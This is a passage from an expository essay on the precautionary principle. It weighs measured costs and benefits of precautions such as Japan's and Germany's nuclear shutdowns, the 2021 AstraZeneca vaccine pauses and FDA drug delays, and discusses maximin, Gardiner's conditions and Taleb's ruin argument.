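| $7.25 million | 28 | 23 more deaths | 84 fewer deaths |
| $14.7 million | 14 | 9 more deaths | 98 fewer deaths |
| $75 million | 4 | 1 fewer death | 108 fewer deaths |

Whether the rule saves lives on balance therefore depends on the choice of estimate. At either of the lower prices, the answer depends on how dangerous arsenic is at low doses. At the highest price, the rule saves more lives than are lost even on the low estimate, but a margin of one life is too thin to rely on. Sunstein does not endorse any price. He says only that reasonable people believe in the link between spending and deaths, and that in the worst case spending $200 million might cause as many as thirty deaths. That is enough for his case against the strong form of the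 precautionary principle, but a regulator deciding on the limit needs to know which figure is most likely to be right.

Ordinary cost–benefit analysis sets a higher bar than health–health analysis. The EPA valued a life at about $6 million in 1999 dollars, so a rule costing $200 million had to save about 33 lives a year to be justified by the lives saved alone. Health–health analysis requires only 14, because it assumes one death for every $14.7 million in costs. The two methods would therefore lead to different conclusions only if the rule saved between 14 and 33 lives a year. Health–health analysis identifies the most wasteful rules, and regulators have used it mainly where the law forbids them to weigh costs directly.

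According to *Costly Benefit*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, the EPA expected its arsenic rule to bring benefits of about $170 million a year at a cost of about $200 million. Sunstein (2002), in *The Arithmetic of Arsenic*, found that reasonable assumptions could put the benefits anywhere from nothing to $560 million, and the lives saved anywhere from none to 112. He concluded that no decision was obviously right for the agency. If the rule saves no lives, any deaths caused by its cost are a net loss.

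Neither calculation includes the contaminated private wells that worried Whitman. Adding them would weaken the case for the limit by an amount that depends on how many companies closed and how many of their customers dug wells.

### The benefits that analysts leave out

Rascoff and Revesz object that risk tradeoff analysis looks for a precaution's harmful side effects, or countervailing risks, but ignores its helpful ones, which they call ancillary benefits. This omission biases the method against regulation even if every estimate in it is accurate.

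Their most striking example is the American limit on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, introduced to reduce air pollution. The gas also kills people directly in closed garages. A 1994 study found that idling cars built in 1989 gave off less than a sixtieth as much of it as those built in 1967. Accidental deaths from carbon monoxide fell by half between 1970 and 1987, when population growth and extra traffic should have doubled them. Suicides using car exhaust hardly rose, although the researchers had expected a large increase. Rascoff and Revesz give the total saving as 25,000 lives a year, which is hard to believe because that is nearly as many as all the suicides in the country at the time. But even a tenth of that number would be several times the 212 to 551 lives a year that cleaner air was expected to save.

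Side-benefits can also change the case for a policy whose main benefit is distant. Burning less coal to reduce carbon dioxide also reduces the pollutants that cause smog. The economist Dallas Burtraw and his colleagues estimated that a tax of $25 per metric ton of carbon would bring other benefits worth about $13 to $14 for each ton of emissions it prevented, mostly from lower nitrogen oxide emissions and lower spending on pollution control. An analysis that counted the tax's harm to coal miners' incomes but left out these benefits would make the policy look much worse than it is.

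Graham and Wiener did mention such "coincident risk reductions", but argued that they would be less common than countervailing risks. They reasoned that organised groups push risks onto people who take no part in the decision, while nothing comparable produces accidental benefits. They also expected officials to scale back a rule that benefited people who had given no political support in return.

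Rascoff and Revesz answer that this argument covers only risk transfers and transformations, where someone else bears the new harm. It doesn't explain why a drug, for instance, would have more harmful side effects than helpful ones. Regulators also usually hear from several sides, as when the EPA's negotiations over chlorine included industry and community leaders. Officials often could not reduce the extra benefits, because the same measure that cuts sulphur dioxide from power stations may also cut greenhouse gases. Even where they could, they would have little reason to spend time preventing accidental benefits.

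These replies are strong, but they don't show that side-benefits are as common as side-harms. Rascoff and Revesz's examples from medicine, water treatment and forestry prove that side-benefits exist and can be large. Nobody has counted both kinds of effect in a representative sample of rules.

Rascoff and Revesz point out that companies opposing a rule have good reason to tell the White House or a court about its dangers, but the review may never consider the rule's side-benefits if the agency that wrote it hasn't looked for them. They want agencies to list these benefits when first proposing a rule, and want any future law that requires analysis of countervailing risks to require this too. Sunstein had earlier proposed that agencies should, where feasible, avoid creating countervailing risks greater than the risks they regulate. That test leaves out side-benefits, such as the deaths in garages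 that carbon monoxide regulation prevented.

Neither side really disputes that an assessment should count both the risks a precaution creates and the other risks it reduces. Rascoff and Revesz offer their method as a complement to risk tradeoff analysis, and Sunstein, citing them, accepts that some regulation reduces risks other than its target. Counting both does not save the strong form of the precautionary principle, which does not weigh benefits against harms at all. But it does remove the presumption that closer study will always make a precaution look worse.

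An analyst has to stop counting somewhere, since every effect has further effects. Wiener has called this the "optimal stopping problem". Viscusi argues that child-resistant caps on medicine bottles lull parents into leaving medicines within reach, including those without such caps. Rascoff and Revesz suggest that the caps might instead remind parents that medicines are dangerous. Both effects are plausible, and an analyst who included Viscusi's because it came to mind first would introduce the bias that Rascoff and Revesz criticize. It is fairest to require the same standard of evidence for harms and benefits, and to leave out effects on either side that rest only on a plausible story.

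Some side-benefits are also impossible to count at the time. In 1961 thalidomide, which doctors had prescribed to pregnant women for nausea, was withdrawn from markets worldwide because it caused severe birth defects. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for an inflammatory complication of leprosy. Regulators in 1961 could not have weighed that use, but the birth defects justified the withdrawal anyway.

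## What have bans and delays cost or saved in measured cases?

The arsenic figures were forecasts, made before anyone had built the new water filters. Researchers have also estimated, after the fact, how many people died because governments took or failed to take a precaution. Each estimate compares what happened with what would have happened if the government had decided otherwise. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the researchers reconstruct it.

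### Japan's reactor shutdown

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. By May 2012 every Japanese reactor had stopped. Utilities imported fossil fuels to replace the lost power, and electricity became more expensive. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) estimates how many people died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes as much as before.

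Each of Japan's ten electricity regions had a single power company, and the government had to approve any change in household prices. Prices therefore rose in sudden jumps, at different times and by different amounts. Between January 2011 and December 2014, they rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region, which had gotten 28 percent of its power from reactors, and by 15 percent in Chugoku, which had gotten 3 percent. Households had no influence on these jumps, so the economists could treat them as a natural experiment. They used monthly data from 21 large cities for 2007 to 2014, and adjusted for each city's usual seasonal pattern and for anything that affected the whole country in a given month.

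They found that a 10 percent price rise cut electricity use by about 3 percent. Households took about two months to respond, probably because they learn the price from their bills. One extra day below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by about 0.7 percent, mainly through heart and circulatory disease. Where electricity cost 10 percent more, the effect of freezing weather was about a third larger. Hot weather had no clear effect, perhaps because more than 90 percent of homes in these cities had air conditioning.

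Neidell and colleagues calculated that higher electricity prices caused 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 between 2011 and 2014. The cities held 28 percent of the population, so the national total would be more than 4,500 if the rest of Japan responded in the same way. Other researchers had projected 130 eventual deaths from radiation, and the evacuation around the plant had killed an estimated 1,232 people by March 2015. The 21-city total is slightly lower than those two figures combined, so the claim that expensive electricity killed more people than the accident depends on the national extrapolation. The evacuation was itself a precaution, so precaution was partly responsible for those deaths too.

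The estimate has several weaknesses. The economists gave no range for the total, but the standard error of their key result is about a third of its size, which suggests a range of roughly 400 to 2,200 deaths in the 21 cities. They also attributed the whole price rise to the shutdown, although world oil prices were high and prices rose by 14 percent even in Okinawa, which had no reactors. The extrapolation assumes that other places have similar weather, but the northern region of Hokkaido has about 2,000 freezing hours a year and the Tokyo region only 43. The total could also be too low, because it leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, and prices stayed high after 2014.

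The economists didn't estimate how many deaths the shutdown may have prevented by making another accident less likely. But the abstract of their 2019 working paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, suggested that the decision to stop the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. They dropped that sentence from the published article's abstract.

Some of the harm came from the government's campaigns urging people to save electricity during the shortage. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, found that these campaigns raised mortality, especially on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. *Energy saving policies could put lives at risk as global heating intensifies*, a news report from the European energy-efficiency organisation eceee, gives their estimate as 7,710 premature deaths a year, about 60 percent of them in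 summer. That is several times the toll that Neidell and colleagues attributed to prices, but the two studies measure different causes, so both could be right. The government could have kept the reactors closed without urging elderly people to turn off their air conditioning.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors in 2011, also in response to Fukushima, and shut the last three in April 2023. In a working paper, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a machine learning model on hourly data to predict each power plant's output from demand, fuel prices and other conditions. They then used it to predict output with the closed reactors still running, and estimated the difference in pollution, deaths and costs.

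An infographic, *The Unintended Consequences*, by Jeffrey Winters, gives estimates for 2017 that closely match the working paper's.

| | With the phase-out | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (terawatt-hours) | 86.2 | 139.4 |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 | 154.3 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 |
| Net exports | 17.2 | 27.4 |
| Deaths a year from power-plant pollution | about 8,550 | about 7,410 |

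Hard coal replaced more than half of Germany's lost nuclear power and caused about 900 of the roughly 1,140 extra deaths a year. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reports that the working paper put the cost of the extra pollution at $8.7 billion a year, out of a total of $12.2 billion. That implies a value of about $7.6 million per life lost.

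Jarvis and colleagues lowered their estimate before publishing the final article in 2022. It gives a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The working paper used data up to 2017, while the final study used data up to 2019 (Deschenes, *Out of phase*, 2022). The figure of 1,100 deaths comes from the working paper and does not correspond to the lower published range. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by the campaign group WePlanet, gives a much larger estimate of 24,000 premature deaths. It applies general health-impact factors to the extra coal, which is a cruder method than modelling each power plant.

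The published study concludes that the phase-out cost more than it was worth unless policymakers greatly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident. A break-even analysis, which finds how likely a harm must be to justify the cost of a precaution, makes this conclusion easier to judge. If a severe accident would cost Germany €400 billion, an illustrative figure, the closures would have to prevent an accident with a 0.75 to 2 percent chance of happening each year to justify their yearly cost of €3 billion to €8 billion. That is one severe accident every 50 to 130 years from only part of one country's reactors. People who put a much higher price on an accident, or who worry a lot about nuclear waste, could still defend the policy.

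It is harder to say how long the harm lasted. Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out*, compared Germany with a "synthetic" Germany, an average of other European countries with nuclear power, weighted to match Germany's emissions before the policy. They found that Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were higher than the synthetic country's for some years after 2011, but that the gap had closed by 2023 because German renewable power grew faster. They measured carbon dioxide, not the pollutants that kill people nearby, though burning less coal reduces both.

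Their result means that the phase-out became harmless only if it caused the growth in renewables. Germany already had an ambitious programme to replace fossil fuels. If it would have built the same wind and solar plants anyway, keeping the reactors would have let it close coal plants sooner, and the phase-out was still causing deaths in 2023. The infographic's figures are based on this second case, with the same renewable output in both columns.

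### Three days without a vaccine

The European suspensions of the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 lasted days instead of years and came during an emergency, so they are the closest of these cases to a hold on an urgent order. Italy first acted on 11 March, according to the economics site VoxEU, when its medicines agency stopped using one batch after reports of very rare blood clots. Several European countries then paused the vaccine altogether.

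The physicist Davide Faranda and his colleagues modelled how many additional deaths a three-day pause would cause if no other vaccine replaced the missing doses. In a statement from AIP Publishing, which published the study, Faranda estimated about 260 in France and 130 in Italy. Because the side effects were uncertain, the researchers also used worst-case assumptions to set an upper limit on the deaths the vaccine might cause. In the model, vaccinating at double speed for three days afterwards did not offset the additional deaths, because people who caught the virus during the pause had already begun to infect others.

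These are modelled deaths, and the difference between the countries is puzzling. Faranda attributed it to the virus spreading faster in Italy, but faster spread should make a pause more deadly, and Italy has the lower figure. The combined total is therefore more useful as a rough indication of scale than as a count. The University of Reading's *Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine delays could cause thousands of additional deaths* (2021), which announced a study of the same two countries, gave a higher toll for longer delays.

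A French doctor quoted in a New Statesman commentary estimated that vaccinating 100,000 people over 50 a day earlier saves 15 lives. By the end of March 2021, Britain's medicines regulator had recorded 19 deaths from the rare clots after about 20 million doses, or roughly one death per million doses. Even if it had missed nine out of ten such deaths, 100,000 doses would have caused about one death, compared with the 15 lost by waiting a day. The comparison is less favourable to vaccination for young adults, who faced less risk from the virus and more from the clots.

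The commentary argued that precaution suits environmental decisions better because waiting there has no direct costs, but environmental delays can have direct costs too. A country that delays replacing its coal plants, for example, loses lives to air pollution every year.

The officials who paused the vaccine were right about the danger, as researchers soon confirmed that it caused the clots. They also hoped that a careful response would maintain public trust, but it is unclear whether it did. Survey evidence suggests that the controversy and suspension contributed modestly to vaccine hesitancy, which was already rising. Vageesh Jain and Paula Lorgelly compared vaccination in countries that paused with countries that did not. But AstraZeneca had major supply problems at the same time, as the science blog Absolutely Maybe pointed out, so lower vaccination in a country could reflect a shortage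 of doses rather than a loss of trust.

A pause also gives regulators time to learn, and in this case they found out within weeks which age groups were most at risk. But they could have studied the reports while doctors continued to vaccinate older people, who had the most to gain. The pause did harm mainly because it applied to everyone.

### Hazards that governments left alone

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* documents harm from acting too late. By 1965 scientists had a plausible but unproven hypothesis that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to a Dutch estimate cited in the report, a ban in 1965 would have avoided about 34,000 of the roughly 53,000 asbestos victims projected for 1969 to 2030.

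These deaths, which came from delaying a precaution, far exceed the estimated toll of Japan's shutdown, in a country with about an eighth of the population, though over a much longer period. Like the other figures, this one is a projection. A full comparison would subtract any cancers that substitutes would have caused, but those would have to be extremely common to reverse the result.

Critics had often claimed that precaution produces many false alarms. In response, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), written for the second volume of *Late lessons*, examined the examples of such alarms. It drew on an earlier literature search and expert interviews that had found 88 cases described as false positives.

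They concluded that only four were genuine false alarms. In some of the other cases the risk had proved real, and in others scientists had not yet settled the question. Some alarms had never led to regulation. Others involved a tradeoff between two risks, or looked false only because critics had considered too narrow a range of harms.

One of the four was saccharin, a sweetener people turned to after the US banned cyclamate. Saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats, but researchers later concluded that the mechanism behind them does not operate in humans. Another was swine flu. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and researchers linked the vaccine to some cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis. Vaccination was itself the precaution in that case, unlike in March 2021, when the precaution was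 to stop vaccinating. The other two were food irradiation and a maize disease.

Finding only four false alarms among 88 examples that critics themselves had offered seriously weakens the critics' claim. But it doesn't mean that only about 5 percent of precautions misfire, because the 88 cases weren't a random sample of government precautions, and some unresolved cases may still turn out to be false alarms. More importantly, Hansen and Tickner asked whether the feared hazard was real, not whether the precaution did more good than harm. The AstraZeneca suspension would pass their test because the clots were real, even though it probably caused more deaths than it prevented. Germany's phase-out would pass too, because nuclear accidents do happen. Their review is good evidence against the claim that precautions mostly target imaginary dangers, but it doesn't address Sunstein's complaint about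 the risks that precautions create.

### Drug approval, where either error kills

Drug regulation provides measured evidence of both the costs and the benefits of delay. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the examiner at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept refusing to approve it because she thought the evidence of safety was inadequate. By the time doctors in Europe and Australia realised that the drug caused birth defects, it had injured about 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had very few cases, most of them caused by samples the company had given to doctors for trials.

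Kelsey first worried about nerve damage in adults, not birth defects. Other countries were already using the drug, and evidence of birth defects emerged while she waited, so the delay protected American children from a harm that nobody had identified when it began. Not every country can benefit from delay in this way, because the evidence came from countries that used the drug first.

In 1962 Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe. The extra trials took time, and critics began to count the patients who died while waiting. The best evidence on the delay comes from a change in 1992, when drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of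 life. Even if faster review was to blame for every death from drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn, the loss was at most 56,000 years. So the old delays had done more harm than good. However, companies still had to run the same trials, so the study supports faster review but not lower standards of evidence.

How much evidence to demand is a separate question. In a typical trial, a drug passes if a result as good as the one observed would occur less than 2.5 percent of the time when the drug does nothing. A stricter threshold lets through fewer useless drugs but rejects more useful ones, unless the company recruits more patients. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, looked for the threshold that minimises the expected harm from both errors. In simplified form, that harm is

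The expected harm of a drug approval rule is (chance the drug is useless × chance it passes × harm of approving it) + (chance the drug works × chance it fails × harm of rejecting it).

How strict a drug trial's threshold should be depends on the disease. In a made-up example, a trial using the usual 2.5 percent threshold has an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that works, and the drug is as likely to work as not. Loosening the threshold to 25 percent makes a useless drug ten times as likely to pass, but cuts the chance of rejecting a good drug from 20 percent to under 2 percent. The looser threshold is better if wrongly rejecting a drug does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as wrongly approving one. For a disease that kills most patients within a year and has no good treatment, wrongly rejecting a drug does far more harm than wrongly approving one.

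Isakov and colleagues estimated the harms from data on how much death and disability each disease causes. By their estimates, the best threshold depends on the disease. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, it was around 25 percent, about ten times looser than the usual standard. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was between 1 and 1.5 percent, so the usual standard was slightly too lax.

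These thresholds depend on how the researchers scored the harm of side effects and of the diseases, so someone with different values would get different numbers. A regulator who approved one in four of the useless drugs tested for pancreatic cancer would also leave doctors less sure which treatments to use. The calculation also doesn't cover the problem with thalidomide, which worked as a sedative and so could have passed a strict test of effectiveness. Regulators needed safety tests in pregnancy, which they rarely required at the time. Still, the comparison between diseases supports what Kelsey did, because patients lose very little by waiting longer for a new sedative.

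### What selected cases can establish

The vaccine suspensions are a clear counterexample to the claim that delay is always safe, and one is enough to refute it. The claim that precaution usually misfires is about frequency, so no single case can refute it. The asbestos figures and the review of false alarms show that the examples cited for this second claim don't support it, but how often precaution misfires remains unknown.

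To estimate that frequency, researchers would need to list every precaution that governments considered in some field, then choose cases from the list without knowing how they turned out. The cases above were chosen for other reasons. Economists studied the nuclear shutdowns because they were sudden and large, which makes their effects easier to measure, and the European Environment Agency set out to collect warnings that officials had ignored. The number of examples on each side therefore mainly reflects what researchers chose to study.

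Successful precautions are also harder to see than failed ones. Kelsey is famous because other countries sold thalidomide, and the birth defects there showed what she had prevented. If every regulator had refused the drug, nobody would have known that it caused birth defects, and a later economist might have listed it among the useful sedatives lost to the drug lag.

The problem is worst for catastrophes that have never happened. Doctors could count blood clots within weeks, and reactor accidents, though rare, have happened often enough for analysts to roughly estimate their probability. For an unprecedented disaster, researchers could still measure the money spent, output lost or medicines delayed because of a precaution, but they would have to assume the probability that it prevented anything. A regulator who counted only the measured effects would reject every such precaution, including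 one that had saved millions of lives.

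## When is it reasonable to guard against the worst case?

A government has to decide whether to guard against a disaster even if it has never happened. It can do so without probabilities by using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not knowledge of how much better one is than another. Writers who wanted to make the precautionary principle precise therefore tried maximin early on.

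Maximin is absurd as a rule for every decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with two alternatives, using numbers to measure how good each outcome is.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative 1 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Alternative 2 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Maximin selects Alternative 1 because its worst outcome is 6, compared with 5 for Alternative 2. Choosing it means giving up 8 points in Scenario 1 to gain 1 point in Scenario 2. Maximin selects Alternative 1 even if Scenario 1 is 99 percent likely, when the expected value is 6.99 for Alternative 1 and 14.9 for Alternative 2. Alternative 2 has the higher expected value whenever the chance of Scenario 1 is more than one in nine.

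The example assumes that nothing important lies between 5 and 6. If a patient dies at 5 and survives at 6, choosing Alternative 1 no longer looks foolish. Defenders of maximin mostly look for situations like this one, where the worst outcome is much worse than anything the safer option could bring.

Other rules that don't use probabilities can give the opposite advice. Under minimax regret, you work out how much worse off each option could leave you than the best choice you might have made, then pick the option for which that gap is smallest. In the table above, this rule favours Alternative 2, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 8 for Alternative 1. In Hansson's example of a dying lake, the two rules imply different ideas of caution. He scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm that iron acetate would do to animals drinking the water at −5.

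| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because treatment could leave a dead lake and sick animals. Minimax regret favours treatment, because doing nothing could lose a lake that iron would have saved. Hansson thinks maximin is the truly precautionary rule, since precaution means avoiding the worst. The economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

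### Gardiner's four conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the situations in which maximin is reasonable. His article *A core precautionary principle* (2006) takes its main idea from John Rawls, the American political philosopher. Rawls had used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He thought they would protect themselves against the worst position, but he also called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Gardiner turned those circumstances into what he called the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, which recommends maximin when four conditions hold:

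1. The decision-makers have no reliable information about how likely the outcomes are.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so only credible threats count.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two options. Option A either gives you $100 or gets you shot, and Option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. You have no idea how likely each outcome is. Almost everyone would take B, as maximin recommends, because an extra $50 matters very little compared with being shot.

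Changing the example shows that the case for caution depends on these conditions. If the chance of being shot were one in ten million, A might be the better choice, because the first condition would no longer hold. If you needed the full $100 for medicine to save your child, you would care a lot about the extra $50, so the second condition would fail. The guaranteed minimum must also be tolerable, or there is little reason to settle for it. Jonathan Aldred reads the second condition as a claim that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them, which would explain why a person might refuse a gamble however large the prize.

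The fourth condition is hard to reconcile with the first. To dismiss a threat as unrealistic is to make a claim about its probability, which the first condition assumes we don't know. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, suggests that Gardiner must mean cases where we know that the chance of some outcome is trivial, even though we can't put numbers on the rest. David Resnik, who defends a different version of the precautionary principle, offers another solution. He calls a threat plausible if scientific arguments support the hypothesis behind it, for example because the hypothesis explains the facts well or resembles earlier cases. Chemists' 1974 warning about CFCs was plausible in this sense because it followed from known reactions, although nobody could yet say how likely serious damage was.

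Gardiner thinks one can reasonably argue that climate change meets the conditions. The climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage may be catastrophic, and the world economy can manage the cost of stabilising emissions. He presents disputes about climate policy as disagreements about whether the conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable. This is useful even to people who reject his conclusion, because they can see which claim to dispute.

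Sunstein disputes the second condition, because he thinks it implausible that governments should care very little about what they would lose by following maximin on climate change. They would have to spend a great deal immediately, and he expects that this would raise energy prices enough to increase poverty and unemployment. Gardiner also thought the conditions might fit genetically modified crops, and the social theorist Jon Elster had argued for maximin on nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein says both examples now look "badly out of date". Elster meant his argument to avoid judgements about probability, but he made one when he set aside sun, wind and water power as too doubtful to be more than side options. It is therefore hard to know whether a real case satisfies the conditions, even when it appears to on paper.

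*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that the principle doesn't capture what people mean by precaution at all, disputing Gardiner's claim that it matches our intuitions about the central cases. It offers instead a handful of precautionary practices from navigation, which nobody can rank from weak to strong. The paper may be right about the word "precaution", but B is still the sensible option in the choice between the bullet and the slap, whatever one calls the rule behind it.

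### Sunstein's principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm

Sunstein published two precautionary principles in a law review article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the same year Gardiner's article appeared. They limit his earlier attack, because in them he accepts that some harms deserve special precautions.

Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle says that when regulators face damage they could never undo, and don't know how large or likely it is, they should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Suppose that draining a marsh would bring a benefit worth 100, but there is a 10 percent chance that the marsh holds something worth 500, which draining would destroy. Draining it now has an expected value of 100 − 50 = 50, so it seems worthwhile. But if a one-year survey costing 5 would settle the question, the government could wait for the result and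 drain the marsh only if the survey found nothing. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85, and even a survey costing almost 40 would be worth buying. The argument depends on learning something during the delay, because waiting a year without a survey would only postpone the same decision. It also weakens when waiting does irreversible harm of its own, as in a drug lag.

Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against worst-case scenarios. One reason is that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from an unlikely catastrophe. If an event with a yearly chance of one in 10,000 would kill 100 million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, yet a minister may never think about it. Another reason is that politicians put off precautions whose costs are immediate and whose benefits are distant. The last is Knightian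 uncertainty, in which the probability of a catastrophe cannot be estimated.

The first two reasons support doing the ordinary calculation properly and acting on it in time, which a defender of cost–benefit analysis can accept. Sunstein goes beyond that, towards maximin, only under Knightian uncertainty. Even then he would not return to the strong form, because he wants regulators to consider a precaution's costs and the dangers it creates.

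### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk and former options trader, and his four co-authors argue that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe global harm without near-certainty that it is safe. They hold that the people proposing the action must prove its safety, because such harm is what probability theorists call a ruin problem, in which a system can fail completely and never recover.

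Averages mislead when ruin is possible. Suppose a gambler can stake everything she owns on a bet that doubles her money 60 percent of the time and otherwise takes it all. The bet returns 20 percent on average, so if she wants to maximize her expected winnings, she should accept it every time. After ten bets, her average result is about six times the money she started with, but she has a 99.4 percent chance of having nothing. The average comes entirely from the 0.6 percent chance that she wins every bet and ends up with 1,024 times her starting money. A gambler who wants to keep playing should care about her chance of going broke, and a species has a similar reason to care about its chance of extinction.

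Small risks of ruin also build up. If an activity has a probability *p* of causing ruin in any one year, the chance of getting through the year is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of ruin at some point is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the risk of ruin is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of ruin is about 10 percent within a century and about 63 percent within 1,000 years, and it keeps rising towards certainty. A risk that looks acceptable to each generation may therefore be unacceptable to all of them together.

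The calculation assumes that the yearly risk never changes. If it started at 0.1 percent but fell steadily, halving every fifty years as engineers learned from experience, the total chance of ruin would be only about 7 percent, however long the activity continued. A constant but tiny risk also adds up to little, since a yearly risk of one in a billion comes to about one in a million over 1,000 years. So the formula is a strong argument against a persistent risk of appreciable size, but it doesn't show that every conceivable risk of ruin is intolerable. Someone has to give a reason for thinking that *p* is not vanishingly small. Taleb and his co-authors answer that a lack of observed harm doesn't rule out a hidden risk, and that models of complex systems contain only the part of reality that scientists can reach. This is a good reason to distrust alarming models as well as reassuring ones.

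The formula also applies to inaction. Suppose that people already face a 0.1 percent yearly risk of ruin from pandemics, and that a new medical technology would halve that risk but has a one-time 1 percent chance of causing ruin itself. Over 1,000 years, the chance of ruin is about 63 percent without the technology and 40 percent with it. A rule that requires near-certainty that the technology is safe would forbid it and leave people in more danger.

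Defenders of the argument can reply that humans have survived natural hazards for at least 200,000 years, which they almost certainly would not have done if the yearly risk of extinction were 0.1 percent. Natural risks of extinction must therefore be much smaller than that, and a new technology has no such record. This is convincing for natural hazards, but it does not help with dangers that people have already made, such as nuclear weapons, because continuing as before has no long record of safety either. The formula can't settle whether the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes something new. That requires judging the evidence on each side, which is much harder when delay could itself be catastrophic.

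### Four objections to maximin under uncertainty

Sunstein returned to maximin in his 2024 article and weighed four objections to using it when nobody knows the probabilities. He rejected two and partly accepted the others.

One objection is that the argument is trivial. If society could remove an unknown risk of catastrophe for $1, it obviously should, with no need for a philosophical principle. Sunstein thinks the cases that best fit Gardiner's conditions are like this, because people who care little about what they give up lose almost nothing. Disputed cases involve much larger sacrifices. Removing the worst case from every pandemic might mean keeping everyone at home indefinitely, and removing it from artificial intelligence would sacrifice large gains in money, health and safety. To use maximin in such cases, a defender has to drop the second condition and argue that large sacrifices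 are justified, which Sunstein says is far from obvious.

The charge that Gardiner's principle is trivial seems less damaging than it sounds, because people can go decades without taking a cheap and obviously sensible precaution, as the history of asbestos and other early warnings showed. But its triviality does mean that the principle settles fewer arguments than its name suggests.

Economists have usually objected that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. They raised this against Rawls in the 1970s, arguing that people will accept a slightly worse minimum for the chance of a much better life. Suppose one option has a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 percent chance of a terrible outcome. The other has a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second option because its worst outcome is slightly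 better, but hardly anyone would choose it.

Sunstein rejects the objection because the example supplies probabilities, while maximin is meant for cases without them. He concedes that the objection works if we know the probability lies within a narrow band, such as between 0.02 and 0.05 percent. His answer defeats the example but not the whole objection, because even without probabilities, maximin lets a tiny difference between the worst outcomes override an enormous difference between the best ones. That attitude is extreme whether or not "infinite risk aversion" is the right name for it, and his own test, described below, is partly a way of avoiding it.

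Other economists say that Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist. Milton Friedman wrote that we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event. A person who drives because she is afraid to fly has in effect put a number on the danger of each, and regulators do the same whenever they make a decision. Sunstein replies that such numbers describe the chooser and give no information about the world. An observer could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labrador retrievers make about cars and strangers, he notes, but this does not show that dogs never face uncertainty. He also imagines an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions, where you win $1,000 for drawing a blue ball and lose $1,000 for drawing a green one. Even if you agree to draw, nobody can work out from your choice how many of the balls are blue.

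When the probabilities are unknown, some theorists would treat all the possibilities as equally likely, under the principle of insufficient reason. Sunstein calls this arbitrary. In the urn example, if we count the colours as blue and green, each gets a probability of one half. If we count light green and dark green separately, blue drops to one third, although nobody has learned anything about the balls.

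Sunstein seems right that a number elicited in this way has no special authority, but Friedman's side still has a practical point. A regulator who refuses to estimate a probability must still act, and the decision will make sense only if the danger is above or below some level. It would be better to state that level.

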